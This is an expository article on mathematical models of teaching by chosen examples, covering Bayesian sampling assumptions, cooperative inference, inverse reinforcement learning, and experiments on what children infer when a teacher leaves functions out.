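# Teaching by chosen examples and demonstrations, and how it differs from manipulation

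## Choosing evidence for someone else: the basic concepts

Teaching by example means choosing evidence to lead another person to believe something true. A parent does this by pointing at three different dogs while saying "dog", and a carpenter does it by planing a board slowly in front of an apprentice. Cognitive scientists, computer scientists and roboticists have built mathematical models of this kind of teaching. Economists use much the same mathematics to study persuasion, in which the person choosing the evidence wants to change someone else's beliefs or actions and may not care whether those beliefs are true.

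In all these models, a sender chooses evidence and a receiver changes their beliefs because of it. If the sender aims to make the receiver's beliefs correct, the sender is a teacher and the receiver is a learner. A selection policy is the sender's rule for deciding what to show, given what the sender knows to be true.

The receiver usually cannot see the selection policy, so what they conclude depends on the policy they assume. Suppose two onlookers watch someone press button A on an unfamiliar device with two buttons, and a light comes on. The first onlooker assumes that the person pressed a button at random, concludes that A works, and forms no view about B. The second assumes that the person knows the device and is teaching people how it works, and concludes that B probably does nothing, since a teacher who knew of a second function would have shown it. If B does nothing, the second onlooker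 has learned a truth that the first missed. But if B plays a tune, and the person merely wanted some light, the second onlooker now holds a false belief that the first does not, even though the demonstration was the same and nothing about it was fake.

In *Learning from others*, Shafto, Goodman and Frank give a similar example about coffee in Paris. A tourist buys a cup in one café, and a woman from your neighbourhood buys one in another. In a third café, a second neighbour buys a cup, catches your eye and nods at it. All three bought coffee, but the third café is the best bet because the second neighbour deliberately pointed the coffee out to you. The tourist probably walked in at random, and the first neighbour may have been in a hurry.

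### Bayes' rule

To put numbers on such inferences, the models treat belief as probability. A hypothesis is one candidate account of how things stand. For the device there are two: under h1 it has only function A, and under h2 it has functions A and B. The sender may demonstrate one working function. (The example is a cut-down version of a toy that Shafto, Goodman and Frank analyse.)

The receiver's degree of belief in a hypothesis before seeing anything is its prior, here 1/2 for each. The likelihood is the probability that the receiver would see this particular evidence if the hypothesis were true. The degree of belief afterwards is the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

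P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here d is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The denominator, P(d), is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

With two hypotheses and equal priors, the rule gives h1 a posterior of 1/(1 + r) after a demonstration of A, where r is the probability of that demonstration under h2 divided by its probability under h1. The receiver cannot determine r from the device alone, because r depends on how the sender chooses what to show. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) complain that most models of learning had ignored this and assumed, often implicitly, that examples come from an uninformative random process.

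### Where the examples come from

That random process can take two forms, which lead to different conclusions. In weak sampling, the sender picks an item without regard to the hypothesis and then labels it correctly. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths imagine a speaker with the concept "cat" in mind who picks any object in the room, say a desk, and reports that it is not a cat. On the device, weak sampling means pressing one of the two buttons at random. The chance of pressing A is 1/2 whether or not B works, so r is 1, the posterior of h1 stays at 1/2, and the learner finds out nothing about B.

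In strong sampling, the sender draws at random from the true instances. The speaker picks one of the cats, and on the device the sender draws from the functions that work. Under h1 the draw has to be A, while under h2 it is A only half the time, so r is 1/2 and the posterior of h1 rises to 2/3. Navarro, Dry and Lee give the general form in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*: when two hypotheses both fit the example, strong sampling multiplies the odds in favour of the narrower one by the ratio of their sizes. The effect builds up over repeated draws, so after three independent draws of A, a learner who assumes strong sampling gives h1 a probability of 8/9, while one who assumes weak sampling is still at 1/2.

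A teacher considers which rival ideas an example would rule out, as well as whether it is true. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a lesson on "even numbers" that uses three examples. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely in a random draw with replacement, and both contain only even numbers, but a newcomer who saw the first would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". On the device, a demonstration of B establishes h2, so a teacher who knows that B exists has good reason to show it. A learner who trusts the teacher will therefore take a demonstration of A as evidence that there is no B. If the sender shows B whenever B exists, r falls to 0 and a learner who sees A becomes certain of h1.

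| What the receiver assumes about the sender | Chance of seeing A under h1 | Chance of seeing A under h2 | Belief in h1 after seeing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses a button at random (weak sampling) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Draws at random from the working functions (strong sampling) | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Shows B whenever B exists | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always shows A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Taking evidence at face value means crossing out the hypotheses it excludes and leaving the rest in their old proportions. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern state that this is correct exactly when the receiver is equally likely to get the evidence under every remaining hypothesis. Only the top and bottom rows of the table meet this condition, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that real situations meet it rather rarely.

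One of their examples is an old puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will die. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who is doomed, and the jailer says "b". This seems to lower a's risk from 2/3 to 1/2, but the risk stays at 2/3 if the jailer picks a name at random when b and c are both doomed. If c is spared, the jailer has to say "b", just as h1 forces a demonstration of A. If a is spared, the jailer says "b" only half the time. By the same arithmetic as in strong sampling, c's chance of being spared is 2/3 and a's is 1/3. If instead the jailer never says "c" when "b" would also be true, a can infer from the answer "c" that b is safe and that a will die. The jailer tells the truth in both cases, but what a should believe depends on how the jailer chooses between true answers, which a may not know.

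Very young children seem to be sensitive to how evidence is chosen. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) showed 15-month-olds a box of 12 yellow balls and 4 blue ones. The experimenter took out three blue balls, squeezed each so that it squeaked, and then gave the infant a yellow ball. Only 33% of the infants squeezed it, and 38% did in a repeat of the experiment. When the experimenter instead turned the box upside down and shook out three blue balls, 76% squeezed the yellow one. Someone who takes three blue balls from a mostly yellow box is probably choosing them because they squeak, which suggests that the yellow ones don't. There is no reason to infer this if the blue balls just fall out. Each group had only 15 to 17 infants, but the shaken-out group differed clearly from both of the others.

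Adults differ in how they assume examples are sampled. Navarro and colleagues model a learner who thinks that each example is strongly sampled with probability θ and otherwise weakly sampled. For the device, this gives h1 a posterior of (1 + θ)/(2 + θ), which runs from 1/2 to 2/3 and equals 3/5 when θ is one half. In their two experiments, most people generalised as if they believed in some such mixture, but θ varied a great deal from person to person. To predict a demonstration's effect, a sender therefore has to guess the receiver's assumptions as well as know the facts.

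### Reasoning about another's reasoning

The models become recursive because the teacher has to guess what the learner will conclude from the evidence. A learner who knows this may consider why the teacher chose that evidence over other evidence, and a careful teacher will allow for that too. To end the regress, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, follow the usual practice in models of conversation and start from a "literal" listener, who takes the evidence at face value.

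Researchers count the steps as levels. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) defines a level-0 agent as one that has beliefs only about the state of the world. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about what a level-0 agent believes and wants, and each higher level adds beliefs about the one below it. A level-0 receiver sees A light up and notes that A works. A level-1 sender predicts this and chooses what to show accordingly. A level-2 receiver considers what a level-1 sender would have shown if B existed. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths instead define the ideal teacher and learner by continuing the reasoning until another round changes nothing.

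People reason only a few steps deep about what others are thinking. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) cites a model by Camerer and colleagues which, fitted to a large body of game-playing data, put the average depth at 1.5 steps. The same survey describes artificial agents that gained little from going deeper than level 2 in repeated rock-paper-scissors and in negotiation. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) gives a range of one to three steps for people, and adds that this limit applies to reasoning on the fly in unfamiliar situations. Choosing examples for a learner requires about the same depth.

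### Showing a goal

A sender's choice can be informative even when the sender isn't teaching. Shafto, Goodman and Frank describe a box with two buttons and a light. The light may need button A, button B or both together, or it may not depend on the buttons at all. Bob presses both and the light comes on. If Bob was pressing at random, the three remaining explanations each have a probability of 1/3. If Bob knows how the box works and wants the light on, the probability of "both together" rises to 1/2, because Bob would then have had to press both, whereas if one button were enough, he would have pressed both only half the time. In an experiment by Goodman, Baker and Tenenbaum, adults who believed the presser knew the box and wanted the light on concluded that it took both buttons, while those who saw an ignorant presser were unsure.

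In that story the observer knows the goal and works out the mechanism. An observer may instead know the mechanism and have to work out the goal, which requires a formal model of purposeful action. The standard one is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, the actions available in each state, a transition function that gives the state each action leads to, a reward function that assigns each state a number for how desirable it is, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects the largest expected total of discounted reward. Since people are not perfectly optimal, Ho and colleagues have the agent choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the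 total reward the agent can expect from taking that action and then acting optimally. When λ is close to 0 the agent nearly always takes the best action, and when λ is very large it acts almost at random.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Suppose an observer knows that both buttons on the device work, and wonders whether a user values only the light (worth 1, with the tune worth 0) or values the light and the tune equally. The user presses A. With λ close to 0, that press has probability 1 if only the light matters and 1/2 if both do, so from equal priors the observer gives "only the light" a probability of 2/3. This is the same number as under strong sampling, because to the observer, a user who does what they like is drawing at random from the actions that serve the goal. With λ at 1, the probability falls to about 0.59.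 More observation does not always identify the reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the problem ill-posed because many reward functions lead to the same best behaviour. For example, a user who values the light at 10 presses the same button as one who values it at 1. Observing behaviour in a different environment can help. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs that, for experts who act by a soft rule of this general kind, demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can resolve an ambiguity that remains with only one.

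### What makes a sender a teacher

Standard IRL assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task, with no audience in mind. If the demonstrator does consider an audience, the model must also specify what the demonstrator wants the audience to believe, which need not be true. Shafto, Goodman and Frank remark that their framework accommodates lying and deception as easily as teaching.

The calculations in the table do not distinguish between motives that lead to the same choice of evidence. Someone who likes the light always shows A, and so does someone who wants to hide the tune. Their selection policies are identical, so they have the same effect on any given receiver. A policy that looks helpful also doesn't prove that the sender wants to help. A teacher may show B whenever B exists, but so may a salesperson who earns more when customers think a device does two things, and who would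 have faked the tune if that were possible. Bayes' rule uses the probability of a demonstration under each hypothesis. A motive affects the calculation only by changing those probabilities, and different motives can produce the same ones. This leaves open what in such a model, if anything, marks the sender as a teacher.

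## How a helpful teacher and a trusting learner reason about each other

In Shafto and colleagues' 2014 model, teachers differ from other senders in how they choose evidence. The teacher knows which hypothesis is true and favours evidence that would lead the learner to believe it. The learner knows that the teacher chooses this way and interprets the evidence accordingly.

Each half of the model is one equation. Let T(d | h) be the probability that the teacher shows evidence d when hypothesis h is true, and let L(h | d) be the learner's belief in h after seeing d. Then:

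T(d | h) ∝ L(h | d)^α

L(h | d) = T(d | h) × P(h) / Σ T(d | h′) × P(h′)

The first equation describes pedagogical sampling. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the teacher works out the right-hand side for every piece of evidence that fits h, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The second equation is Bayes' rule with the teacher's selection policy as the likelihood. The sum runs over all hypotheses h′.

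The exponent α controls how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful evidence. At α = 0, the teacher ignores the learner and picks true evidence at random. At α = 1, the teacher chooses evidence in proportion to how strongly it would make the learner believe the truth, so evidence that would bring that belief to 80% is four times as likely to appear as evidence that would bring it to 20%. As α goes to infinity, the teacher shows only the evidence that produces the strongest belief in the truth, choosing evenly between ties. That would be ideal if the teacher knew exactly how the learner thinks, but Shafto and colleagues note that it works less reliably if the teacher is slightly wrong about the learner. They set α to 1 in all their predictions. A negative α would make the teacher favour the most misleading evidence, which is a simple model of deceit.

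### Solving the equations on the device

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is fixed-point iteration, which starts with a guess at the teacher's selection policy, computes the learner's beliefs from it, computes a new policy from those beliefs, and repeats both computations until the policy and beliefs stop changing.

On the device, suppose h1 (only A works) and h2 (A and B both work) have equal priors. After seeing A, a learner who assumes strong sampling assigns h1 a probability of 2/3. If the teacher knows that h2 is true, showing A would lead this learner to assign h2 a probability of 1/3, while showing B would raise it to 1. A teacher with α = 1 chooses between the examples in proportion to these probabilities, so she shows A with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. If h1 is true, she has to show A. A learner who expects this policy therefore assigns h1 a probability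 of 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5 after seeing A.

In the next round the teacher allows for this more suspicious learner and shows A under h2 with probability (1/5)/(1/5 + 1) = 1/6, which raises the learner's belief in "only A" to 6/7. One round later, the teacher's probability is 1/8 and the learner's belief is 8/9. After k rounds the learner's belief is 2k/(2k + 1), which tends to 1. In the limit, a teacher who knows about B always shows it, and the learner takes a demonstration of A to mean "only A".

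Other values of α lead to different beliefs, even from the same starting point:

| α | 1st round | 2nd round | 3rd round | 4th round | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.732 | 0.746 | 0.749 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.889 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.992 | 0.9999 | 1 |
| Infinity | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*The learner's belief in h1 after seeing A*

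At α = 1/2 the learner never becomes certain, because the teacher keeps showing A a third of the time even when B works. At α = 1 the learner approaches certainty slowly, and its belief passes 99% only in the fiftieth round. People who reason one to three steps deep would stop long before then. Shafto and colleagues claim only that people's choices and conclusions resemble the solution, not that people go through the rounds in their heads.

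### Why there are several solutions

The two equations don't require A to mean "only A". With equal priors and α = 1, they also hold for any p if the teacher shows A with probability p under h1 and 1 − p under h2. At p = 1/2, the demonstrations carry no information. At p = 0, the teacher and learner share a reversed code in which B means "only A" and A means "both".

The reversed code would work for arbitrary signals such as flags, but not for demonstrations, because nobody can demonstrate a function that doesn't exist. Strong sampling builds this constraint into the starting distribution by giving B a probability of zero under h1. Multiplying and rescaling leave that probability at zero, so p = 1 is the only solution the iteration can reach.

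The starting distribution also depends on what the teacher can show. Shafto and colleagues start from strong sampling when the teacher can give only positive examples, and from weak sampling when the teacher can also show what is not the case. Suppose the teacher on the device may also press a button that does nothing. From a weak-sampling start, a demonstration of A leaves the learner at 1/2 between "only A" and "both" in every round, because a teacher who wanted to convey "only A" could have pressed B to show that it does nothing, just as a teacher who wanted to convey "both" could have pressed B to play the tune. The learner can take A to mean "only A" only if the teacher had no more direct way to show that B does nothing.

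### Tests with human teachers and learners

Shafto and colleagues first tested the model with a rectangle game. A teacher sees a rectangle on a board and marks points to help a learner work out where it is. The computer labels each point as inside or outside the rectangle, and the learner sees only these labelled points. If the teacher marks two inside points at opposite corners, and the learner expects this, the learner can draw the smallest rectangle that contains both. A learner who did not trust the choice of points would need six to be certain: two inside points to fix the rectangle's minimum extent, and four outside points to show that it extends no further on any side.

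The experiment had 73 students, of whom 18 played the teacher before playing the learner. After a correction for area, 87% of the points these 18 chose inside the rectangle were in its corners. Of the points they chose outside, 97% were in the band closest to the rectangle. Another 26 students only played the learner. The experimenters told them that a teacher had chosen the points, but a program had generated them. The remaining 29 picked two points themselves and found out whether each was inside the rectangle.

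When both points were inside the rectangle, the two groups who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew tight rectangles with the points in the corners, but those who had picked their own points did not. When one point was inside and the other outside, only the students who had already taught put the inside point in a corner, and the others tended to do the opposite. The students without a teacher were also looking at different points, which weakens the comparison.

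A second experiment removed this weakness by giving learners the same examples but telling them different things about who or what had selected them. The category was a type of card with a line on it, and 27 cards showed how the line's length varied around an average. Twenty-eight people each chose three cards to teach the category to someone else. Random draws would mostly produce three medium lines, but nearly half of the teachers chose one short, one medium and one long, as the model predicted. Another 84 people then saw three cards selected either by a teacher or at random, and were told, truthfully or not, which it was. Those who were told that a teacher had chosen the cards accepted a narrower range of new lines as members of the category. People who saw random cards but believed that a teacher had picked them accepted the narrowest range. Random cards tend to leave out the extremes,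 and these learners thought the omission was deliberate.

In the third experiment, teachers showed how three variables affected one another by choosing two to switch on, or the same one twice. For each of three causal structures, their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher. Learners then saw ambiguous demonstrations. In one, the teacher switched on the same variable twice, and the other two came on both times. The first variable may cause both others, or it may start a chain in which the second causes the third. Someone teaching the chain would have done better to switch on the middle variable the second time, so the repeat suggests that the first variable causes both others. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen the demonstration drew this conclusion more strongly than learners who thought somebody was exploring. But when a cause unexpectedly failed or succeeded,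 only learners who had first acted as teachers drew the predicted conclusions.

Teaching first made a difference in two of the three experiments. Shafto and colleagues suggest that people who have taught remember which examples they would use for which idea, and recall the answer instead of reasoning it through. If so, how well a learner interprets teaching depends partly on having taught something similar.

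The model can also account for teachers who avoid borderline cases. In an earlier experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people taught categories of figures that were hard to tell apart, and they preferred examples well away from the boundary. Shafto and colleagues' model produced a similar preference when they assumed the learner had imperfect eyesight, because such a learner may mistake a borderline example for a member of the other category.

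In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked people to teach more complex rules called regular expressions. These are patterns that pick out strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" or "anything in square brackets". The 39 teachers whose data they analysed could type as many matching and non-matching strings as they liked. Many typed a matching string and then changed it slightly so that it no longer matched, for example by following 12345 with 1234A. When Ouyang and Frank grouped strings that differed by only a couple of characters, each set had an average of 3.27 groups, compared with about 5 expected by chance. Matching strings began 102 groups, and non-matching strings began 28.

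Each of these examples depended on the one before it, and their order carried information, so they were neither independent nor exchangeable. Most learning algorithms assume that examples are both, and so miss what the teacher meant to convey by contrasting neighbouring examples.

Ouyang and Frank then built two simulated learners, one that took the examples at face value and one that assumed a helpful teacher. Each had to choose among three candidate rules. In a favourable case, the trusting learner gave the correct rule a probability of 0.8, and the face-value learner gave it 0.25. At α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues had used, the trusting learner did no better than the face-value learner. Ouyang and Frank suspect that human teachers choose more selectively than α = 1 implies.

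### Teaching as repeated rescaling

Later mathematical work looked at when this kind of mutual reasoning succeeds. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, put the model in the form of a table with a row for each piece of evidence and a column for each hypothesis. For the device, the entry is 1 if the demonstration is possible under the hypothesis and 0 if it isn't:

| | h1: only A | h2: A and B |
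|---|---|---|
| Show A | 1 | 1 |
| Show B | 0 | 1 |

Dividing each column by its sum gives the teacher's selection policy, and dividing each row by its sum gives the learner's beliefs. With equal priors and α = 1, the whole calculation consists of alternating between these two steps, a procedure called Sinkhorn iteration.

Yang and colleagues measure success by the average probability that the learner infers the teacher's intended hypothesis. On the device, the score is 5/8 when the sender draws at random from the working functions and the learner takes the evidence at face value. If the learner knows that the sender draws at random, the score rises to 2/3. One round of mutual reasoning raises it to 4/5, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. For tables with as many pieces of evidence as hypotheses, Yang and colleagues proved that a perfect score is possible exactly when there is only one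 way to pair each hypothesis with a different piece of evidence that fits it. The device meets this condition because B cannot stand for h1, which leaves A for h1 and B for h2.

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that the iteration converges for any such table, square or not, as long as no row or column is all zeros. One of their examples is the device's table. They start with the rows, which corresponds to a learner who takes the evidence at face value, and belief in h1 then rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6, towards the same limit of 1. Convergence is slow here because one entry, the teacher's chance of showing A under h2, has to shrink to zero. When no positive entry has to shrink to zero, the error falls by a roughly constant factor each round.

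Wang and colleagues also prove that small changes to the table do not overturn the result, which matters because a real teacher and learner rarely agree on every number. Even so, a small change has a noticeable effect in the device example. Suppose a dead button B occasionally seems to play a tune, perhaps because a phone rings next door, so that under h1 the learner would expect to see "B works" one time in a hundred. Rescaling a two-by-two table never changes the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other. This ratio starts at (0.99 × 0.5)/(0.5 × 0.01) = 99, so it must still be 99 at the end. The final ratio is p²/(1 − p)², where p is the learner's belief in h1 after seeing A, so p is about 0.91. If the false tune occurs one time in ten, p is only 3/4. The learner can therefore be certain that A means "only A" only if a dead button B can never seem to work.

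The same calculation works with unequal priors if the rows and columns are rescaled to match them. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) connects this version to optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. Cooperative inference is the special case in which a term that rewards spreading the choices out has a weight of 1.

*Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (Wang, Wang and Shafto, 2020) extends this model from a single act of teaching to a series of examples. Before each example, the teacher and learner both rescale the table using the learner's current beliefs as the new prior. The order of the examples therefore affects the conclusion, unlike in ordinary Bayesian learning from independent draws. Wang and colleagues proved that the learner's belief converges on the truth if every entry in the table is above zero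 and the learner did not rule out the truth at the start. In simulations with random tables, the cooperative pair usually learned faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner given randomly drawn examples. For square tables larger than 17 by 17, the cooperative pair learned faster in the long run in every simulated case.

These results assume that the teacher knows the learner's prior. When the simulations gave the learner a different prior from the one the teacher assumed, the chance of eventually reaching the truth fell roughly in line with the mismatch. The three researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that if the two priors differ by less than ε, the chance of success stays above 1 − ε/q, where q is the prior the teacher thinks the learner gives to the truth. With ε at 0.05, the chance of success would stay above 90% for q = 1/2 but only above 50% for q = 1/10, so the teacher has the least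 room for error when the learner finds the truth unlikely.

With enough random evidence, an ordinary Bayesian learner reaches the truth unless its prior rules it out. But a cooperative learner with a mistaken teacher may become certain of something false, even though teacher and learner are both trying to cooperate.

### When teacher and learner misjudge each other

The teacher may also be wrong about which hypotheses the learner is considering. Suppose a teacher wants to convey that both buttons work and shows B, believing this is conclusive because it rules out "only A". If the learner also thinks it possible that only B works, and gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the demonstration is ambiguous. A teacher conveying "only B" would have to show B, while a teacher conveying "both" could equally well show either button. The learner therefore assigns probability 2/3 to "only B", and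 further rounds of reasoning do not change this.

Adults seem to make this kind of mistake. In *When teaching breaks down*, a conference paper that led to a 2023 journal article, Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues gave adults a simple teaching task. The adults were confident that they had taught well, but learners new to the task failed to learn. The researchers compared the adults' choices with those of a rational teacher in a formal model, and traced the failure to examples that were good for the hypotheses the adults had in mind but didn't address others that a newcomer would find plausible.

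In the regular-expression study, for example, Ouyang and Frank showed the teachers' strings to other people, and some who were supposed to learn "exactly five digits" concluded that the digits had to be in increasing order. A teacher who types 12345 because it is the easiest five-digit string to think of may not notice that it also fits this other rule.

Teachers may also know things about learners that the model leaves out. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked 151 people to teach three short patterns of coloured beads by making a single ten-bead necklace containing all three. Suppose the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 stand for the two colours. The necklace 0000000111 is consistent with 13 wrong sets of patterns, while 0001100011 is consistent with 46, so the pedagogical model is more likely to choose the first. This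 model fitted people's choices better than random sampling from the valid necklaces did, and it produced simpler necklaces, although nothing in it rewards simplicity.

People's own necklaces were simpler still. People tended to lay out the patterns one after another from the left, apparently expecting the learner to read the necklace like a line of text. When Ham and colleagues added a left-to-right preference to the pedagogical model, the fit improved. In a second experiment, 295 learners recovered the most patterns from the human necklaces, without knowing which necklaces came from people and which from a model.

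The same experiment gives less support to the model's account of learners. Learners found an average of 0.99 of the three patterns, while a simulated learner that assumed only strong sampling found 1.17. Knowing that the necklace came from a teacher gave learners no measurable benefit beyond what random sampling would have justified. Some may not have been paying attention, since in 30% of trials learners reported patterns that the necklace did not contain, but excluding those trials improved the results only slightly.

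The teacher and learner may not perceive the same things. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths point out in *Show or Tell?* that studies of teaching usually assume shared perception, and they report that a mismatch harms teaching by demonstration less than teaching by explanation.

The model also assumes that the teacher knows the truth. A teacher who has never discovered B will show A in good faith, and a trusting learner will wrongly conclude that B does nothing. A more careful learner can allow for this by considering the probability k that the teacher would know about B if it existed. Suppose a teacher who knows about B always shows it. The chance of seeing A under h2 is then 1 − k, and belief in h1 after seeing A is 1/(2 − k). This belief is 0.91 when k is 0.9 and 0.67 when k is 0.5. Children also take a teacher's knowledge into account when they interpret what the teacher leaves out.

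Finally, the model lets the teacher choose only evidence that is consistent with the truth, but science teachers often present Newtonian mechanics or Bohr's picture of the atom as if it were correct and replace it later. *Talk at CogSci 2026* (2026) offers an explanation of this practice, which educators call "lying to children". If learners can revise their beliefs only to a limited extent at a time, the best example is the one that brings them closest to the truth. A false example may bring them closer than a strictly accurate one, so a teacher who knows the truth and wants them to reach it may have reason to use the false one.

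## What learners infer from what a teacher leaves out

A teacher can mislead a learner without showing anything false. A well-meaning parent who shows a child the light on the two-button device but forgets the tune may leave the child believing that button B does nothing. Psychologists call this under-informative teaching, or a "sin of omission".

The omission is evidence against B only if the teacher would have known about B and would have shown it. The earlier formula, 1/(2 − k), includes the probability k that the teacher knows about B. If a teacher who knows about B shows it with probability w, the learner's belief in "only A" becomes 1/(2 − kw). If k and w are both 0.9, this is 0.84. If either is 0, the belief stays at 1/2. An expert who has to leave after the first demonstration therefore gives the learner no more evidence about B than a novice who has never pressed it.

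Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, extend this inference to a toy with many parts, few of which do anything. The rarity of working parts matters if the teacher can also show that a part does nothing. With equal priors, demonstrating A then gives the learner no information about B. But if the learner starts out thinking that B has only a one in ten chance of working, a teacher who knows that B works can teach the learner a lot by showing it. When the teacher shows A instead, one round of mutual reasoning at α = 1 lowers the chance that B works from 10% to about 2%. A learner who thinks the teacher pressed a button at random stays at 10%. Children may doubt that a toy has more functions even without a lesson, but only a lesson should increase their doubt.

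### What children do after a lesson

Bonawitz and colleagues tested this on 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. The toy was a tangle of coloured tubes with four hidden functions. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a mirror image. In the pedagogical condition, the experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice. In the interrupted condition, she did the same, then remembered something she had to write down and hurried off. In the naive condition, she said she had just found the toy, and set off the squeak as if by accident. In the baseline condition, she showed the child the toy but none of its functions. She then invited every child to play and figure out how the toy worked.

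| Condition | Average play time | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 119 s | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 s | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Naive | 133 s | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Baseline | 206 s | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

The interrupted group is the most useful comparison. These children saw the same demonstration and heard the same introduction as the taught children, but had reason to think the lesson was unfinished. They found more of the toy's other functions than the taught children did, although Bonawitz and colleagues tested the taught group only against the other three groups combined. The taught children also tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute, so their shorter play time does not explain the whole difference. The difference was about half a function per child, and even children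 who had seen no demonstration missed most of what the toy could do.

A second experiment looked at children who overheard a lesson. A good teacher chooses evidence to suit the learner's existing beliefs, so a bystander should draw conclusions from an omission only if the lesson would have suited the bystander too. The experimenter taught one group of the 64 children directly. Two other groups watched from two metres away while she taught either another child or the watching child's parent. A fourth group heard her say to herself that she liked making the toy squeak, and saw her do it.

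Children who were taught directly tried an average of 3.13 kinds of action and found an average of 0.50 other functions. Those who watched another child being taught tried 3.94 kinds and found 0.75 functions. Those who watched a parent being taught tried 5.31 and found 1.31, and those who watched the experimenter amuse herself tried 5.13 and found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues cannot rule out that the children paid less attention to a parent than to an unfamiliar child, but they point out that children who watched a parent being taught learned the squeak as well as those who watched another child.

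In these lessons the experimenter both chose the function and told the child that this was how the toy worked. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, separated the choosing from the telling in an experiment with 148 Hungarian preschoolers. Children who saw a demonstration and then heard "This is how this toy can be played with!" tried 4.44 kinds of action, compared with 6.16 when the experimenter broke off after the demonstration. Children who found a function by themselves and then heard the same sentence tried 5.75 kinds, close to the 6.09 for those who found a function and heard only "Super".

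This fits the model of a trusting learner. If the child found the function, the adult did not choose it over others, so the child has no reason to conclude that there are no others. The sentence still affected what the children played with, since both groups that heard it spent just over half their time on the function they had seen or found. But the groups may have differed from the start, because Zsoldos and Király replaced ten children who would not or could not find a function on their own.

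The wording of a lesson can also affect how children explore and learn. *Flexible Minds in Context* (Sebree, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment in which 220 children aged three to seven heard either "This is how my toy works" or "I wonder how this toy works", and saw an adult turn on a light by pressing a button or by waving a finger in the air. Children explored more after the surprising wave, and the "I wonder" wording strengthened this effect. The thesis also cites work by Yu and colleagues in which a knowledgeable teacher asked questions instead of giving instructions, and children learned the function without losing interest in the rest of the toy. *Pedagogical questions promote causal learning in preschoolers* (2020) also found that children learned more when questions replaced some of the instruction, but it did not compare a teacher's questions with other kinds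 of questions.

### How learners judge the teacher

A learner who later discovers a function the teacher left out learns something about the teacher as well as the toy. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes experiments that Gweon, Pelton, Konopka and Schulz did on this in 2014. Children aged six and seven explored a toy until they had found everything it did. The toy had four functions for some children and one for others. They then watched a puppet teach another puppet about the toy by demonstrating one function. The children who knew of three more functions rated the teacher as much less helpful. In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy. Children who had already seen this teacher leave functions out explored the new toy more thoroughly.

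Bayes' rule gives the same result on the device. Suppose a learner thinks a teacher is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful teacher shows B nine times in ten when it works, while a careless one always shows A. If the learner knows that both buttons work and sees the teacher show A, the chance that the teacher is careful falls from 1/2 to 1/11. When the teacher then shows A on a second, unfamiliar device, the learner's belief in "only A" rises from 1/2 to just 0.52. Without the earlier omission, it would have risen to 0.65. The same is true if the first device had only one function, because a careless teacher would have given the same complete lesson by luck.

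Younger children are less consistent in judging teachers who leave things out. In *Order Matters*, Gweon and Asaba (2018) asked children to rate two puppet teachers from 0 to 20. Each teacher demonstrated one function of a toy, but one toy had only that function and the other had four. Six- and seven-year-olds gave the complete teacher an average of 15.3 and the incomplete one 8.3, whichever they saw first. Four- and five-year-olds made a similar distinction only if they saw the complete teacher first. Five-year-olds who saw the incomplete teacher first gave that teacher 15.9 and the complete teacher 15.0.

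Gweon and Asaba suspect that young children have trouble thinking, unprompted, of what the teacher could have done instead. Seeing a different kind of good teacher first, one who named familiar objects correctly, did not help. But when four-year-olds watched both toy teachers and were then asked which did a better job, 72% chose the one who gave the complete lesson. Children this age already explore less after an incomplete lesson, so an omission can mislead them before they can reliably rate the teacher lower for it.

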